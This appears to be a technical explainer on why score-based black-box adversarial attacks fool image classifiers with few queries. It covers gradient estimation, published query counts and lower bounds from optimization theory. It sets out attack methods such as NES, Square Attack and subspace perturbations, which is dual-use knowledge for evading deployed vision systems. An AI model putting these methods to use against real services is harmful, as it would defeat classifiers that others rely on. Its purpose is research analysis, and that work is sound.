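# Why black-box attacks on image classifiers need far fewer queries than worst-case bounds predict

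## How score-based attacks work and how many queries they use

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The most studied targets are image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a score for each possible class. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn a confident, correct answer into a wrong one. Anyone who has the network's weights can find such a change quickly by calculating how each pixel value affects the scores. An outsider has to discover those effects through queries, submitting a picture each time and reading the scores. A photograph at the usual resolution has well over a hundred thousand values to try, but outsiders succeed with a few thousand queries, and often with a few hundred.

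### The attack setting

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. In a score-based attack, the black-box attacker sees the scores for any image submitted; in a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the winning label. Each submitted image counts as one query. Queries take time and often cost money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues noted in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that Clarifai, a company selling image recognition over the internet, charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries beyond a small allowance, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

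They also measured how much seeing the scores reduces the number of queries. On Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, the median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see every score and 2.7 million when the attacker could see only the top label. These attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network choose a specific wrong class, picked at random. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong class will do. The query counts below are for untargeted attacks unless otherwise noted.

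The attacker usually tries to increase a loss L that grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls, such as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that class. The attacker can compute L from the returned scores, so each query gives one value of L.

Attacks limit how much the image may change, since replacing a cat with a dog would make the task trivial. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets every value move by up to 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Typical budgets in the two norms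 allow changes of very different sizes. Moving all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input by 0.05 gives a change of ℓ2 length 25.9 (own arithmetic), while *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives 4.0 as a typical ℓ2 budget. Some recent attacks don't use a norm limit. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator and requires only that the result look natural, so its query counts are not comparable with those of norm-bounded attacks.

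### White-box attacks: FGSM and PGD

Most early score-based attacks imitate a white-box attack but use an estimate of the gradient instead of the true gradient. The input gradient g is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the d values in the image, where d is the input dimension. Adding a small change v to the image changes the loss by about g·v, the sum of each derivative times the change to its value.

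Under an ℓ∞ budget the best choice of v is easy to read off. Each value may move by at most ε whatever the others do, so the attacker moves every one of them by the full ε, upwards where the derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change is v = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

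FGSM takes one large step and trusts the gradient at the starting image for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size η and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(gₜ) )

The projection Π puts the image back within the budget if a step has carried it outside. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of its original; for ℓ2 it means shrinking the total change to length ε. The ℓ2 version also replaces sign(gₜ) with the normalized gradient. (The name says descent although the attacker is climbing the loss.)

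### From queries to a gradient

A black-box attacker cannot differentiate, but can nudge the image and watch the loss. The finite difference

( L(x + h·u) − L(x) ) / h

approximates g·u, the slope of the loss in the direction u, when the step h is small. If h is too large the curvature of the loss spoils the estimate, and if it is too small rounding errors do. Letting u run over the d single-value directions gives every component of g in turn. It takes d queries, plus one for L(x).

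In an invented example, an image has only three values, its loss is 1.00, and its true gradient is g = (2, −1, 2). The loss is exactly linear nearby. Raising only the first value by h = 0.01 gives a loss of 1.02, so the first derivative is 0.02/0.01 = 2. Doing the same for the second and third values gives losses of 0.99 and 1.02, so their derivatives are −1 and 2. The attacker recovers g exactly with four queries, one for the original image and one for each raised value.

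Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method of optimization that Ilyas and colleagues turned into an attack, probes random directions instead. It draws a vector u whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, queries the image on both sides, and weights u by the slope found. With n such pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [ L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) ] / (2σ) · uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the probe. Suppose the first draw is u₁ = (1, 0.5, −0.5) and σ = 0.01. The two losses are 1.005 and 0.995, the slope is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the estimate so far is (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). It is a poor one. Its alignment ρ with the true gradient, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.14, two of its three signs are wrong, and an FGSM step based on it would lower the loss. Let the second draw be u₂ = (0.5, −1, 1). The losses are 1.04 and 0.96, the slope is 4, and the second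 term is (2, −4, 4). The average of the two terms is (1.25, −1.875, 1.875). Now ρ is 0.92 and all three signs are right, so FGSM would take the same step as with the true gradient.

Each term equals (g·u)u when σ is small, and its average over all draws of u is g, because the entries of u are uncorrelated and have variance one. In three dimensions NES has no advantage, since it used four queries to approximate a gradient that four queries could have given exactly. It helps when d is large, because the attacker can stop after any number of pairs and step along the current estimate. In experiments on Inception v3, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used 100 NES queries per step for ℓ∞ attacks and 10 for ℓ2 attacks.

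An attacker might try to estimate g more accurately by combining the same measurements differently. Each finite difference gives one linear equation about g, so k of them give k equations in d unknowns. The standard method for such a system is least squares, which picks the shortest vector consistent with all the equations. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES comes close to this solution, and argues that no estimate consistent with the measurements has a smaller error if the attacker knows nothing about g in advance. The proof's numerical bound is too loose to show this closeness by itself. For 100 queries and d = 300,000, it allows the two estimates' inner products with g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², although they can never differ by more than ‖g‖² (own calculation). The estimates are close because 100 random directions in so large a space are almost perpendicular to one another, and for perpendicular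 directions of equal length the two formulas agree up to scale.

### The gap, and how papers count queries

Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so d = 268,203, and estimating one gradient value by value takes 268,204 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran NES against the same network on 10,000 images and reported that a whole attack took an average of 1,735 queries for ℓ∞ and 2,938 for ℓ2. At 100 queries per step, 1,735 queries allow about 17 steps of PGD. Estimating 17 gradients value by value would take about 4.6 million queries (own arithmetic). General bounds for optimization from function values alone also grow with d, so this growth is not specific to value-by-value estimation.

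The averages understate how many queries NES used, because they cover only successful attacks, under a cap of 10,000 queries per image. NES failed on 22.2% of images in ℓ∞ and 34.4% in ℓ2. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages rise to roughly 3,570 and 5,370 (own arithmetic). These figures still underestimate the queries needed to fool the network on every image, since the failed attacks would have needed an unknown number of queries beyond the cap. Even so, estimating one gradient value by value takes 50 to 75 times as many queries as a whole attack.

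Average query counts are especially misleading for comparing attacks, because each average covers only the images that the attack solved. In *Prior Convictions*, an attack that carries information over from one step to the next averaged 1,781 queries in ℓ∞, slightly more than NES. But it failed on only 11.6% of images, and the additional images it solved were harder, which raised its average. On the images that NES had also solved, it averaged 1,214 queries.

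Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. They tested a defence that distorts the returned scores, using a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images. With the defence, one attack's success rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71%, and its average query count fell from 112 to 11. The average fell because the defence blocked nearly all attacks except those on images that need very few queries, not because it made the attack faster.

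The cap on queries per image also affects the average. Javeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries, whereas *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) allowed 10,000. Both papers ran Bandits, the full attack from *Prior Convictions*, on undefended versions of ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Bandits averaged 252 queries with 87% success under the lower cap, and 428 queries with 99.6% success under the higher one. Other settings must have differed too, because the average for a second attack, Square Attack, fell from 134 under the lower cap to 74 under the higher one. Query counts from different papers are therefore comparable to within an order of magnitude, but not much more precisely.

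### Query counts in 2026

In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues measured an average of 1,406 queries for NES on ResNet-50, close to the 1,397 measured in 2018, but with a failure rate of 0.7% compared with 10.4%. (The 2018 runs used settings tuned for Inception v3.) The large savings come from attacks that don't estimate gradients. Square Attack (2020) changes the colour of a random square of the image by the full ±ε and keeps the change if the loss improves. SignHunter guesses the signs of the derivatives in blocks and keeps the guesses that help.

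*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) added an attack called RIBA. During the attack, RIBA trains a very small network to predict which perturbations will raise the loss, so it can try many candidates without querying the victim model. The paper tests RIBA on Inception v3 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is closer to current practice than the convolutional networks in the older experiments. All the query counts in the table come from attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. The averages and medians cover only successful attacks.

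| Network | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | NES | 99.3% | 1,406 | not given | Dashtbani and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 100% | 314 | not given | Dashtbani and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 100% | 74 | not given | Dashtbani and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | Krone and colleagues |
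| Inception v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | Krone and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | Krone and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 | Krone and colleagues |

On the transformer, the lowest average is 204 queries and the lowest median is 79. With success rates this close to 100%, failed attacks are unlikely to distort these figures much. Query counts still vary widely between images. Square Attack fools Inception v3 on half of the images within 31 queries, but it averages 2,779 queries on the hardest 5%, and those images account for more than half of its overall average (own arithmetic). A theory that explains the query count for the median image may therefore explain little about the hard ones.

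These are the best counts among attacks that use no prior training. Other attackers first train on a substitute network or on earlier attacks, then apply what they learned to the target network. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, DenseNet-169, that succeed 93.71% of the time after an average of 2.12 queries. Two queries can measure the slope of the loss in at most one direction, so the attacker must have learned almost all it knew about how to change the image before the first query.

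### Candidate explanations

If NES is already nearly as query-efficient as possible for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient, then either a poor gradient estimate is good enough, or the gradient and the loss have some regularity that an attacker can exploit. Researchers have proposed five explanations of these kinds. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, may be so close to most images compared with ε that even a perturbation in a poorly chosen direction crosses it. Input gradients at different images may lie mostly along a few shared directions, leaving far fewer than d unknowns. Slowly varying, low-frequency patterns may be unusually effective at fooling networks, which would let the attacker search a coarse grid. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attack uses only the signs of the derivatives, which may take fewer queries to find than the derivatives themselves. Finally,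 the loss may be so smooth around an image that what the attacker learns at one step still holds several steps later.

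## What the dimension-dependent bounds prove

Estimating one Inception v3 gradient takes 268,204 queries if every derivative is measured separately. Optimization theory has other results that grow with d, and they are easy to confuse. An upper bound is a number of queries that is enough for a particular method, while a lower bound is a number below which every method fails on at least one function. Only a lower bound can show that a task is hard, and it applies only to the task for which it is stated.

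### Recovering one gradient exactly

If g could be any vector, an attacker must measure at least d slopes to recover it exactly, whatever directions they choose, because infinitely many gradients fit any smaller set. The early attack ZOO (2017) measured derivatives one pixel value at a time. Even with several shortcuts, Ilyas and colleagues put the number of queries it needed on an ImageNet network in the hundreds of thousands.

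This count is the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient accurately, but the attacker's goal is a misclassified image. The algebra does not rule out finding one with a gradient estimate that is mostly wrong.

### Upper bounds on convergence

According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, methods that search using only function values date back to the 1950s and 1960s, but they came without bounds showing how the number of function evaluations they needed depended on dimension. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved such bounds in a 2011 preprint, published in 2017, for methods that estimate the gradient from random directions, much as NES does.

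The convention in this field is to minimize a function f, so an attacker would take f to be minus the loss. Moving a distance t changes the gradient of f by at most Lt, where L is the smoothness constant (unrelated to the loss L(x)). The strong convexity constant μ is a minimum curvature, meaning that at a distance t from any point, f lies at least μt²/2 above its tangent plane at that point. The ratio L/μ is 1 for a perfectly round bowl and much larger for a long, narrow valley.

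A short calculation shows where the factor d comes from (own derivation, assuming exact slopes). Draw u uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and form the estimate ĝ = (g·u)u. On average ĝ equals g, but its squared length averages d‖g‖², because most of ĝ points in irrelevant directions. For a step of size η, smoothness gives

average of f(x − ηĝ) ≤ f(x) − η‖g‖² + (L/2) η² d‖g‖²

Because of the last term, the step must be short. The best step size is η = 1/(dL), which guarantees an average decrease of ‖g‖²/(2dL). A step along the true gradient guarantees ‖g‖²/(2L), which is d times as much.

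If f is strongly convex, ‖g‖² is at least 2μ times the remaining gap between f and its minimum. Each step therefore shrinks the gap by an average factor of 1 − μ/(dL), and reducing it to δ takes about

(dL/μ) · log(starting gap/δ)

steps. Without convexity, the same inequality shows only that the gradient must become small somewhere along the way. Bringing its length down to δ takes a number of steps of order dL/δ². *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019), a survey, credits Nesterov and Spokoiny with the 1/δ² dependence for non-convex functions. For convex functions they also analysed accelerated methods, which reuse momentum from earlier steps. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, list their accelerated rate as d√(L/μ) times a logarithm. Acceleration improves the dependence on L/μ and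 leaves the factor d alone.

A network's loss isn't convex in the image, so only the dL/δ² rate applies. It guarantees a point where the loss is nearly flat, but the network may still classify that point correctly. An attack can also succeed long before the gradient becomes small.

Upper bounds can also far exceed the number of queries a task needs. Suppose the function is a perfectly round bowl with known L and as many dimensions as an Inception v3 input. The formula for random directions gives 1.2 million steps to shrink the gap to the minimum a hundredfold, or about 2.5 million queries at two per step. But measuring the gradient one input value at a time takes 268,204 queries, and on a round bowl one gradient-descent step then lands exactly on the minimum (own arithmetic). The larger count comes from a method that suits this bowl badly, so a large upper bound is not evidence that attacks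 are hard.

### How a lower bound hides a direction

Theorists prove that every method is slow by imagining an opponent who chooses the function. The simplest version uses a linear loss (own derivation). The opponent picks a gradient g of length 1 at random, with every direction in d dimensions equally likely. The attacker may query any points, then chooses a direction of length 1 in which to move. Moving along g raises the loss the most, and moving in any other direction changes the loss by ρ times that amount, where ρ is the direction's alignment with g.

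After measuring slopes in k independent directions, the attacker knows the part of g that lies in the k-dimensional subspace those directions span. The rest of g is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so moving outside the subspace has no expected benefit. By symmetry, the captured share s, the fraction of g's squared length inside the subspace, averages k/d. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the unseen part of g remains equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining dimensions. The average alignment is therefore at most √(k/d), and getting half of the largest possible rise on average takes at least d/4 slopes, or about 67,000 for Inception v3. A method's worst case cannot be better than its average, so every method needs at least this many slopes for some gradient.

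Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, also used linear functions, but with randomness in the answers. Each measurement gives two function values computed from the same fresh random sample, and the goal is to minimize the average over all samples. They defined the minimax error as the error of the best possible algorithm on the function that is worst for it. Suppose the gradients have typical size G and the search region is a Euclidean ball of radius R. For k pairs of values, they proved a minimax error of at least

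(GR/24) · min(1, √(d/k))

An algorithm cannot guarantee an error below GR/24 until it has used more than d pairs of function values. To reach error δ, it needs on the order of d/δ² pairs, and a known algorithm achieves this rate. With full gradients the order is 1/δ², so working without gradients increases the order by exactly one factor of d. If the algorithm gets only one value per random sample instead of two, the number of samples needed for general convex functions rises to order d²/δ².

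*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proves a bound that relies more on noise. In the proof, the minimum of a round, bowl-shaped function lies at an unknown corner of a small d-dimensional cube. There are at least 2^(d/8) candidate corners, any two of which differ in at least d/8 coordinates. For Inception v3, that is more than 2^33,000 candidates. The cube is so small that the candidate functions have almost the same values everywhere inside it. Each query returns a value with random noise of variance σ², which nearly hides the differences, so one query does little to narrow the list. After T queries, the expected error is still at least of order √(dσ²/T) on some function in the class, so reaching error δ takes at least order dσ²/δ² queries.

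This construction only works if the answers are noisy. Without noise, an attacker with unlimited numerical precision could query a point whose coordinates are proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every candidate corner would give a different value there, so a single answer would identify the right corner (own observation). These noisy results are a poor match for score-based attacks, because an undefended classifier returns the same scores each time for the same image, apart from rounding. The linear argument above still holds with exact answers, and so do two results from 2026.

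### Lower bounds for exact answers

Dorn and colleagues considered smooth convex functions with a minimum somewhere in a ball of radius R. Their attacker receives exact values, may query anywhere, can adapt and randomize, and has unlimited computing power. To come within δ of the minimum with probability at least 2/3 on every function in the class, the attacker needs at least

max( 5d/16, (d/4096) · min(d, √(LR²/δ)) )

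queries, for any δ up to LR²/32. The first term gives 83,813 queries for an Inception v3 input (own arithmetic). An attacker who starts at the centre of the ball has a gap of at most LR²/2, so this is the least it takes to guarantee a sixteenfold reduction of the largest possible starting gap. The second term exceeds the first only for errors below about LR²/1,600,000. For moderate accuracy, known methods match the bound's dependence on d and δ up to a constant factor. The factor d is therefore a property of the class of functions, and no better algorithm will remove it.

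The hard functions are quadratic, and their curvature is determined by a random matrix hidden from the attacker. Each exact function value gives the attacker one linear equation about that matrix. A quadratic function of d variables has (d+1)(d+2)/2 coefficients, so many matrices remain possible after the attacker has measured a few slopes, and the minimum is at different points for different matrices.

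*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proves a lower bound of order d²/log d queries for convex functions that may have sharp creases. The opponent in this proof answers each query so that as many functions as possible remain consistent with all the answers so far, rather than choosing a function in advance. At the end, two of the remaining functions still have minima far apart. (Kerger credits an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, with finding the proof, and reports checking it in the formal proof language Lean.) Although d²/log d is large for d = 268,203, the theorem concerns more precision than any attacker needs when maximizing a loss. With the paper's constant, the permitted error at this dimension is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, on functions whose values range over at most 2 (own arithmetic).

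Successful NES attacks on Inception v3 used an average of 1,735 queries, about 2% of Dorn and colleagues' figure of 83,813. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to algorithms that must come close to the minimum of every function in the class. The attack only had to cross a decision boundary on one network, and it was allowed to fail on some images.

### In what sense NES is optimal

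In the game with the hidden linear gradient g, the attacker's best answer is to move along the known part of g, which is its projection onto the subspace of measured directions. This projection is the least-squares estimate that Ilyas and colleagues compared with NES in *Prior Convictions*.

Write the k probe directions as the rows of a matrix A, scaled to length about 1, so that the measured slopes are y = Ag. The two estimates are

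least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y
NES: Aᵀy

The two estimates differ only by the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which is close to the identity when the probes are almost perpendicular. The theorem in *Prior Convictions* shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, the estimates' inner products with g differ by at most order √((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖².

The paper calls least squares optimal in a narrow sense. One theorem shows that it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator if the errors in the measured slopes are Gaussian, independent and equal in variance. An unbiased estimate needs at least d measurements, because with fewer it misses part of g. Attacks work with k much smaller than d, and for that case the paper relies on an older theorem, which shows that least squares has the smallest variance among estimates that reproduce every measured slope exactly. "Optimal" has a plainer meaning in the hidden-gradient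 game. If every direction for g is equally likely beforehand, no other use of the same answers gives a higher expected alignment than least squares.

An optimal gradient estimate may still be very poor. With 100 slopes on Inception v3, the average alignment cannot exceed √(100/268,203), about 0.019 (own arithmetic), which puts the estimate roughly 89 degrees from the true gradient. These theorems only rank ways of using a fixed set of measurements, so they don't establish how many queries it takes to fool a network.

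### Query complexity over a whole distribution

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) bounds a different quantity. The attacker knows the classification task and the learning algorithm but not the training set, and can ask the classifier only yes-or-no questions about its labels. The attacker must then commit to a rule for perturbing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest number of questions the attacker needs for this rule to cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could, for at least 99% of training sets.

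The lower bound comes from counting. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different attack rules. If each rule works against only a small fraction of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs many possible rules, and q must be large enough to allow them. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, on a simple two-dimensional task, the bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples. For networks with quadratic activations on data from high-dimensional spheres, the bound is of order d, the dimension of the data.

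That last result isn't comparable with the query counts for score-based attacks, though it resembles the other dimension-dependent bounds. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker makes one set of queries for all inputs, whereas NES makes new queries for each image. NES also receives numerical scores, which carry far more information than a yes or no.

### Premises that an attack can escape

The lower bounds are correct, so a successful attack with a few thousand queries must violate at least one of their premises. The easiest premise to drop is that the attacker needs a near-optimal result. In the hidden-gradient game, the number of slopes grows with the square of the desired rise. Half of the largest possible rise takes d/4 slopes, but a tenth takes only d/100, or about 2,700 for Inception v3 (own arithmetic). That is within the range of real attacks and requires no assumption about the network's structure.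 Whether a tenth is enough depends on how far away the decision boundary is.

The bounds also assume an opponent who picks the hardest function in a class, which may look nothing like a trained network. Nobody trained Inception v3 to make its gradient hard to find from its scores. Even within convex optimization, how the bound grows with d depends on the class. Dorn and colleagues show that the dependence falls from d to √d for smooth functions whose minimum lies in a region bounded in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute coordinates. Other bounds replace d with an effective dimension that is small when the function varies mainly in a few directions.

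NES is optimal only if the gradient could point in any direction. If an attacker knew that g lay in a particular subspace of 1,000 dimensions, 250 slopes would be enough for half of the largest rise (own arithmetic). Structure in the gradient helps only if the attacker can use it, however. Ilyas and colleagues checked whether a few large components account for most of the gradient, which would have allowed standard methods for recovering sparse signals. They found that this was not the case in 5,000 Inception v3 gradients, either pixel by pixel or after a wavelet transform, which separates an image into patterns of different sizes and positions.

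Finally, all these estimates of a single gradient use no information from earlier steps, but an attack estimates a series of gradients at neighbouring points. Ilyas and colleagues followed NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9. An attacker who knew the previous gradient exactly would therefore begin the next step with an alignment of about 0.9. Reaching that alignment from new measurements alone would take about 0.81d slopes, or 217,000 (own arithmetic). A real attacker has only a rough estimate of the previous gradient, but can still reuse it in the next step.

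## A poor gradient estimate is enough when the boundary is close

If the budget lets an attacker change an image by ten times as much as it takes to reach the boundary, only a tenth of the change has to be in the right direction. A rough estimate of the gradient's direction is therefore enough. For plausible distances to the boundary, a short calculation gives a query count in the hundreds or low thousands, without assuming that gradients have structure.

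### The estimate for a linear loss

Suppose the loss is exactly linear around an image, and the predicted class changes once the loss has risen by a certain amount. In the ℓ2 norm, the smallest change that achieves this points along the gradient g and has length r, the minimal adversarial distance. The necessary rise is therefore r‖g‖₂. An attacker who moves the full budget ε in a direction with alignment ρ raises the loss by ρε‖g‖₂, so the attack succeeds if

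ρε ≥ r

The alignment only has to reach the distance ratio r/ε. In the game with the hidden gradient, n slopes along random directions gave an alignment of about √(n/d). Setting this equal to r/ε gives the central estimate (own derivation):

n ≈ d(r/ε)²

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528. If the boundary is at distance r = 0.4 and the budget ε is 4.0, the attacker needs an alignment of 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees to the true gradient. That takes about 1,505 slopes, one hundredth of d. Because the ratio r/ε is squared, halving r or doubling ε cuts the number of slopes to a quarter.

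| Distance ratio r/ε | Slopes needed, d = 150,528 | Queries at two per slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 376 | 753 |
| 0.1 | 1,505 | 3,011 |
| 0.2 | 6,021 | 12,042 |
| 0.5 | 37,632 | 75,264 |

(All figures in the table are own arithmetic. NES uses two queries per slope.)

The attack needs fewer queries because it combines the slopes. If an attacker tried 1,000 random directions and kept only the best one, its alignment with the gradient would be about 3.2/√d. Weighting all 1,000 directions by their slopes and adding them gives about 31.6/√d, ten times as much from the same measurements (own calculation).

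Real attacks take many small steps and estimate the gradient afresh at each, but on a linear loss this doesn't change the overall alignment. Suppose each of T steps has length η and uses m new random directions. Each step has an alignment of √(m/d), so together they advance Tη√(m/d) along g. The steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so they move the image a total distance of only about η√T. Dividing the first distance by the second gives an overall alignment of √(Tm/d), the same as one estimate from all Tm directions (own derivation).

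### Random subspaces save no queries

Some attacks search only inside a subspace of k dimensions. The part of g inside it has length √s‖g‖₂, where s is the captured share. Measuring n random directions within the subspace recovers about a fraction n/k of that part's squared length, so the alignment is √(sn/k) and the estimate becomes

n ≈ (k/s)(r/ε)²

It holds for n up to k. Once n reaches k, the attacker knows the full component of g in the subspace, so further queries inside it add nothing. The attack can succeed only if √s is at least r/ε.

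A random subspace captures about k/d of the gradient's squared length, so k/s equals d and the formula is again n ≈ d(r/ε)². The attacker has fewer unknowns to determine, but the subspace contains proportionally less of the gradient. A subspace that captures more of the gradient than a random one of the same size requires fewer slopes. If 1,000 dimensions held a quarter of the squared length, a distance ratio of 0.1 would require only 40 slopes (own arithmetic). One candidate is a subspace built from the main directions of many gradients.

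The geometry behind the random case predates score-based attacks with low query counts. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, separated robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations, using linear and quadratic classifiers as their examples. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then covered everything between the two. They let an adversary choose the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of k dimensions, and proved that for a linear classifier its length is close to

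√(d/k) · r

With k = 1 this is pure random noise, which has to be about √d times longer than the best perturbation, and with k = d it is the best perturbation itself. The theorem holds with high probability and gives explicit constants. For 1,000 classes and k = 250, these constants mean the length is between 0.81 and 1.31 times √(d/k)·r with a probability of at least 98% (own calculation). A second theorem extends the result to decision boundaries whose curvature is small enough.

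The query estimate is this law solved for n. An attacker who has measured the slope along n random directions can find the best perturbation within their span. That perturbation has size √(d/n)·r, so it fits the budget ε when n is at least d(r/ε)².

The law matched trained networks closely. For 1,000 random images per network, Fawzi and colleagues found the smallest adversarial perturbation in a random subspace and in the whole space, then divided the ratio of their lengths by √(d/k). A value of 1 means perfect agreement. When k was one hundredth of d, the average was 1.04 for VGG-19 and VGG-F, two ImageNet networks. Of two versions of LeNet, a small early network, the one trained on handwritten digits averaged 1.05 and the one trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.10. For VGG-19, one hundredth of d is about 1,505 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size contains an adversarial perturbation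 about 10.4 times as long as the shortest one.

They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed the predicted class. These experiments confirm that small perturbations exist in such subspaces, but because the search used the network's gradients, the number of queries a black-box attack needs to find them still comes from the linear calculation.

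### From one image to a fooling rate

The value of r varies between images, so a given number of queries fools the network on only some of them. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) bounds the fooling rate, the fraction of images that some perturbation of length ε within a chosen subspace can push across the boundary. For a two-class classifier with a score f that is positive on one class, the paper defines the margin of an image x as f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂, the score divided by the length of its gradient. When f is linear, the margin equals r.

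Their other ingredient is alignment. Suppose the subspace captures at least a length α of the unit gradient on all but a fraction δ of images, and the gradient is reasonably strong on all but a fraction γ. If the gradient also changes slowly enough, then

fooling rate ≥ (fraction of images with margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

They also prove that, for a convex f, if no image has an alignment with the subspace above α, the fooling rate is at most the fraction of images with a margin of αε or less. The two bounds differ by a factor of two in the margin, which becomes a factor of four in k because a random subspace has α close to √(k/d). For d = 150,528 and k = 1,505, their lemma on random subspaces guarantees an alignment of at least 0.09 on 99.9% of images, averaged over choices of the subspace (own arithmetic).

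The lower bound covers only budgets up to a limit that shrinks in proportion to α, so this limit is most restrictive for small subspaces. If a random subspace has an alignment of 0.1, the gradient must stay steady over ten times the distance that the same budget would need at full alignment. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the bound only on small networks. They ran FGSM in random subspaces against two-layer networks with 784 inputs, some untrained and some with only the last layer trained, and against a fully trained LeNet that distinguished handwritten zeros from eights. The measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted lower bounds in every case. As evidence at ImageNet scale, they cite SimBA, a 2019 attack that perturbs randomly chosen coordinates. It succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while perturbing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 coordinates. From these figures, r would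 be roughly a tenth of the ℓ2 budget or less on a linear loss (own arithmetic).

### A few pixels or all of them

Under an ℓ2 limit, a random set of k pixel values works as well as any other random k-dimensional subspace, because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on those k values. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so leaving some values unchanged doesn't allow larger changes to the others.

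Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, give the distances for a linear classifier with weights w:

r₂ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ and r∞ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If an attacker moves k random values by ε, each in the right direction, the loss rises by a fraction k/d of what moving all of them would achieve. The attack succeeds when k/d reaches r∞/ε. At a distance ratio of 0.1 this means changing 15,053 values and learning the sign of the derivative for each one, which takes 15,053 slopes (own arithmetic).

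Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured this effect. They ran PGD with full access to gradients but confined each perturbation to a random subspace, drawing a new one for every image. Their networks were a small convolutional network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Success depended on both the budget and k, but the curves for different values of k fell almost exactly on top of one another when they plotted success against a single quantity,

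ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that limits the perturbation. For ℓ2, q is 2 and the quantity is ε√(k/d), in agreement with the law for random subspaces. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and it is εk/d. An attacker confined to a tenth of the values therefore needs about 3.2 times the budget in ℓ2 and 10 times in ℓ∞ to do as well as before (own arithmetic). In the ℓ1 norm the rule partly broke down.

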